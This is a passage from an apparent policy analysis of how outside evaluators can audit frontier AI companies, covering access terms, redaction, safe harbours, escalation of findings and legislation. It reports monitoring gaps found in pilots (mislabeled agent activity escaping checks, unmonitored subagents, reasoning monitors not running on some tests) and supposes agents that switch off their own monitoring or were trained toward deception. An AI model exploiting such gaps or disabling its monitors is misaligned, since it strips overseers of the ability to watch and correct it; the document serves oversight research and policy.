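| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they look harder? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand |
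| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer's response |
| Who hears about serious findings? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

GovAI chose the three areas in the first row partly because pilots had shown that outsiders can examine them. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, for example, changing one software setting mislabeled an agent's activity, which made the monitoring system much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A company could introduce a similar flaw with any software update, so GovAI wants evaluators to stay. It accepts periodic reviews as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators, as there probably will be at most companies for some time.

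Under the principles Apollo Research published on 30 September, evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which gives them something specific to test. If a company claims to monitor every internal agent, for example, finding one unmonitored agent would disprove the claim. A company could make only modest claims that it expects to hold up, but Apollo has made this harder by publishing a list of claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make.

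METR's proposal of 14 October would let a developer decline to give METR access to something if METR can tell the public how the refusal affects its findings. GovAI would allow fewer refusals. A developer would grant every relevant request unless it had a specific reason not to, and would have to tell the evaluator the reason. The two rules would work well together, since the evaluator would learn why the developer refused and the public would learn how much the refusal affected the findings.

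Brundage and colleagues look further ahead, to audits that could detect deliberate deception. They recommend eight steps:

- To keep audits rigorous, donors and companies should pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, and governments should create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.
- To increase the number of auditors, the field should set up an accreditation programme, and auditors who act in good faith should get legal protection.
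- To increase demand, governments should settle which AI risks ordinary insurance covers, and require audits of the AI systems they buy.
- To make the two highest assurance levels possible, companies and donors should pay for research, and the most advanced companies should try out the methods early.

The research and the early trials are the most urgent of these for reaching the two higher levels, because neither was feasible when the proposal came out in January. GovAI's plan would provide some of what AAL-3 requires, including a continuous presence. But it would begin with three areas, while AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine any system or decision.

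### What one company can grant

Giving evaluators the right to describe the limits on their access is probably the least burdensome useful step. The evaluator publishes what it asked for, what it did not get and which conclusions were weakened as a result. The company gives up no secrets, although it may have to explain its refusals to journalists. Anthropic has granted a version of this right to METR, and OpenAI has granted one to Apollo and Transluce.

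A company can also define the categories of information it may redact before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. It then can't invent a reason to delete an embarrassing passage, but it risks having left something valuable unprotected. Anthropic accepted defined categories in its October agreement with METR.

The categories of redaction also have to be narrow. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, Dario Amodei's September plan for embedded evaluators would let a developer redact "commercially sensitive" information, though not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Almost any evidence about how fast an AI company's models are improving is commercially sensitive. A category such as "details that would let a competitor copy a training method" would protect the company nearly as well and leave much more information for readers.

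Private interviews would let an evaluator choose which employees to question and speak to them without a manager present. They take up staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may reveal secrets by accident or raise concerns they have not taken to management. The second risk is a drawback for the company but benefits everyone else. METR's October proposal includes private interviews. Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with METR, has come closest to adopting them. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have promised that managers won't find out who said what.

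Finally, a company can promise not to retaliate. Its contract with evaluators would include a "safe harbour", a commitment not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. It would also promise employees in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions. These promises would put little burden on an honest company, though its lawyers would have to write exceptions for real leaks. No frontier developer is known to have published either one. A company that kept both could still get rid of a critical evaluator by letting the agreement lapse, so a minimum term of a year or two would help.

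### A refusal to share training data

Training data is a good test of METR's rule because developers guard it closely and evaluators have a strong reason to want it. Apollo Research has argued that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, so outsiders should assess whole training runs, including the tasks, the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

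Suppose a developer trained a model on 20,000 tasks and claims that none of them rewarded the model for deceiving anyone. An evaluator asks for a random sample. The developer allows sampling from 15,000 of the tasks but withholds the other 5,000, which teach cybersecurity, because it considers them too valuable to show outsiders. The evaluator checks 300 of the tasks it is allowed to see and finds none that rewarded deception.

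Without the right to describe the limits of its check, the evaluator might have to report only that it checked 300 tasks and found no problem. A reader could reasonably conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 per cent of the model's training tasks rewarded deception. That would be wrong, because the evaluator drew its sample from only three quarters of the training tasks.

Under METR's rule, the evaluator would add that its conclusion doesn't cover the cybersecurity tasks, a quarter of the total, because the developer withheld them. The reader could then work out that the evidence is consistent with up to 5,150 bad tasks out of 20,000, or about 26 per cent. The true number may well be zero, but the reader would know that the developer's claim is unproven and roughly where any problem would be.

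The reader still wouldn't know what the withheld tasks contain or whether the developer had a good reason to withhold them. The evaluator could get some indirect evidence by testing copies of the model saved before and after the cybersecurity training. If the model lied about its results in 2 per cent of tests before this training and 9 per cent after it, the evaluator could report that something in that training probably made the model less honest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that in early pilots, developers could run the evaluator's tests on such copies themselves, which would reveal even less to the evaluator but require more trust in the developer.

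METR's rule would fail if the developer could also hide what kind of evidence it withheld. A reader learns almost nothing from "The developer withheld some training data", so the contract should let the evaluator state the general type of the missing evidence and roughly how much was missing. The rule also can't help with evidence the evaluator never learns about, which is one reason private interviews matter.

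### Steps that take several companies or evaluators

Developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated each agreement separately. A standard contract would save legal work and make it obvious when a company insisted on weaker terms than its competitors had accepted. The main drawback for developers is that they could no longer bargain with each evaluator in private. Charnock and colleagues call for contract templates, but no group of developers is known to have adopted one. AEF-1, the documentation standard that Transluce will use at OpenAI, could form one part of such a contract.

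Evaluators could adopt common minimum conditions without the companies' help by refusing work that doesn't meet them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter lists such conditions, and GovAI endorses the letter's core demands on independence. But Apollo's acceptance of OpenAI's limited pilot shows how hard it will be for evaluators to insist on better terms when the alternative is no access.

The developers have also written down some shared practices. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Several companies' safety rules contain similar phrases, such as OpenAI's provision for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Such wording lets a company decide case by case whether to have an evaluation, so it is no substitute for a minimum condition.

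With a shared fund, companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly. Each developer would pay into the fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and someone independent would distribute the money. If covering three risks at six companies cost about $50 million a year, each company's equal share would be roughly $8 million. That is a small sum for these companies, but they might object more to losing control over who received it, particularly if the fund also assigned evaluators at random. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term, but no such fund is known to exist.

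Charnock and colleagues point out that companies that let evaluators in take on legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. This weakens all these agreements, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to join.

### What only a law can supply

A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove that advantage. The regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the owner must admit them. For AI companies, such a duty would take up staff time, create some risk of leaks and end their power to refuse. Illinois has adopted a law requiring developers to hire an auditor from 2028, though mainly to check whether they comply with their own frameworks.

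The EU may go further on access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed draft rules under the AI Act that would cover model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Under such rules, employee-level access would no longer depend on a chief executive's promise, but only the European Commission and the experts it appoints would be entitled to it.

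Legal protection for evaluators also needs a law, because a contractual safe harbour binds only the company that signs it and would not stop a lawsuit by a customer or another outsider. A contract also cannot keep an evaluator's notes out of court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a report by its security consultant. A contract can at most require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

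Experts have wanted a legal safe harbour for years. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a 2024 workshop where many of the speakers wanted one. But a law that kept every evaluation out of court could let a company hide evidence of its own negligence from the people it had harmed. Brundage and colleagues want protection only for evaluators who follow established good practice, and want it to leave no gap in liability. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over the models they assess, but Congress has not passed it.

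A penalty for failing also requires a law. A company can promise to delay a model if an evaluator finds a serious flaw, but the evaluator can't stop it from changing its mind. A regulator with legal powers could fine the company or restrict the model, as the European Commission can. Illinois's audit law allows fines but not restrictions.

Before governments pass any law, their agencies could refuse to buy AI systems from companies without a recent audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A developer could still decline an audit, but it would lose the sale, so this would put more pressure on it than a voluntary accord does. Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging unaudited companies more.

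### When a company ignores a serious finding

Even with good access, an evaluator needs someone to report a dangerous flaw to if the company does nothing about it. Publishing the details may be unsafe, and waiting for the next quarterly report may take too long. METR's public account of its March pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this. The lack of one did little harm there, because Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. For example, METR found that the monitoring system was not catching the work of subagents (helpers that an agent creates), and Anthropic fixed the fault in less than a day.

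For less cooperative companies, Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator first report to a senior employee formally responsible for the company's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If the response is inadequate, the evaluator would go to the board or another oversight body. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can already approach directly. At Anthropic it could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In exceptional cases, the evaluator would give a largely unredacted report to a government body.

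The paper does not say how serious a finding must be to trigger each step. Deadlines would help. For example, if an evaluator found that agents could switch off their own monitoring, the contract might give the responsible employee seven days to fix the problem or restrict the agents, and then give the board another seven. If the company missed both deadlines, the evaluator could notify the government and announce that a serious problem remained, without explaining how to exploit it.

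Government involvement is the hardest step to arrange by contract. A company is unlikely to voluntarily accept a clause that sends evidence of its failures to a regulator, and in the United States it is unclear which body should receive it. The federal testing center has technical staff but no known power to order a fix, while a state attorney general can sue but may not understand the problem. The FRONTIER Act would settle this by creating a federal office to receive verifiers' reports.

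Evaluators also have to stay long enough to see whether anything changes. METR and Redwood left OpenAI in August without verifying its fixes, so they could not have known whether to take the matter further. The continuous assessments proposed in GovAI's paper would solve this problem. The paper also recommends that individual evaluators be free to report serious dangers to the authorities without punishment from the developer or their own employer, which may fear losing its access.

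### Whether weak evaluation delays a law

Some of these steps could do harm if they make companies look safer than they are. A politician who opposes regulation can point to the evaluators inside companies and argue that a law is unnecessary. David Sacks reportedly treated the matter as settled before any auditor had begun work under the White House accord. Customers may also assume that a company with evaluators in its offices has passed a test.

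An accurate statement can mislead people in the same way. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its agents' activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who confirmed the figure without asking what it left out would have increased public confidence in a system that was about to fail.

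Supporters of the voluntary work can reply that a law needs people who know how to carry it out, and that people learn how by doing such work. METR's March exercise at Anthropic is decent evidence for this, because GovAI drew on it to list what future evaluators should test, down to particular logs and settings. If Congress had required such audits in 2025, nobody could have written that list from experience.

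Voluntary steps do not seem to have stopped legislators from pursuing legislation so far. Trahan is strengthening her bill, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in and still support a federal requirement. But the accord is only about two months old, and Congress might have moved faster without it.

On balance the reply is stronger, provided that evaluators can describe their limits. The pilots have found real flaws that companies then fixed or said they had fixed, while the claim that pilots reduce pressure for a law is still mostly a prediction. But an evaluator that can't tell readers what it was unable to see should usually decline the work or keep the results private, because a published report could reassure people more than it informs them. Evaluators can also state, without anyone's permission, which changes would make a conclusion out of date, such as a new model or a change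 to the monitoring.

Events in 2027 could change this judgement. The case against voluntary evaluation would be much stronger if companies cited narrow assessments while lobbying against audit bills, if legislators dropped audit requirements because of the accord, or if OpenAI's second round of assessments gave evaluators no more access than its first. The case for it would be stronger if evaluators gained more access, if companies delayed or changed models because of an evaluator's finding, and if new laws included the methods and contract terms that evaluators had tried.

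From 2028, Illinois will provide a practical test of whether the voluntary pilots helped to make a compulsory system possible. They will have helped if its developers can choose among several auditors whose staff learned the work inside AI companies in 2026 and 2027, but will have contributed much less if the developers mostly hire firms that check paperwork and have never tested a frontier model.
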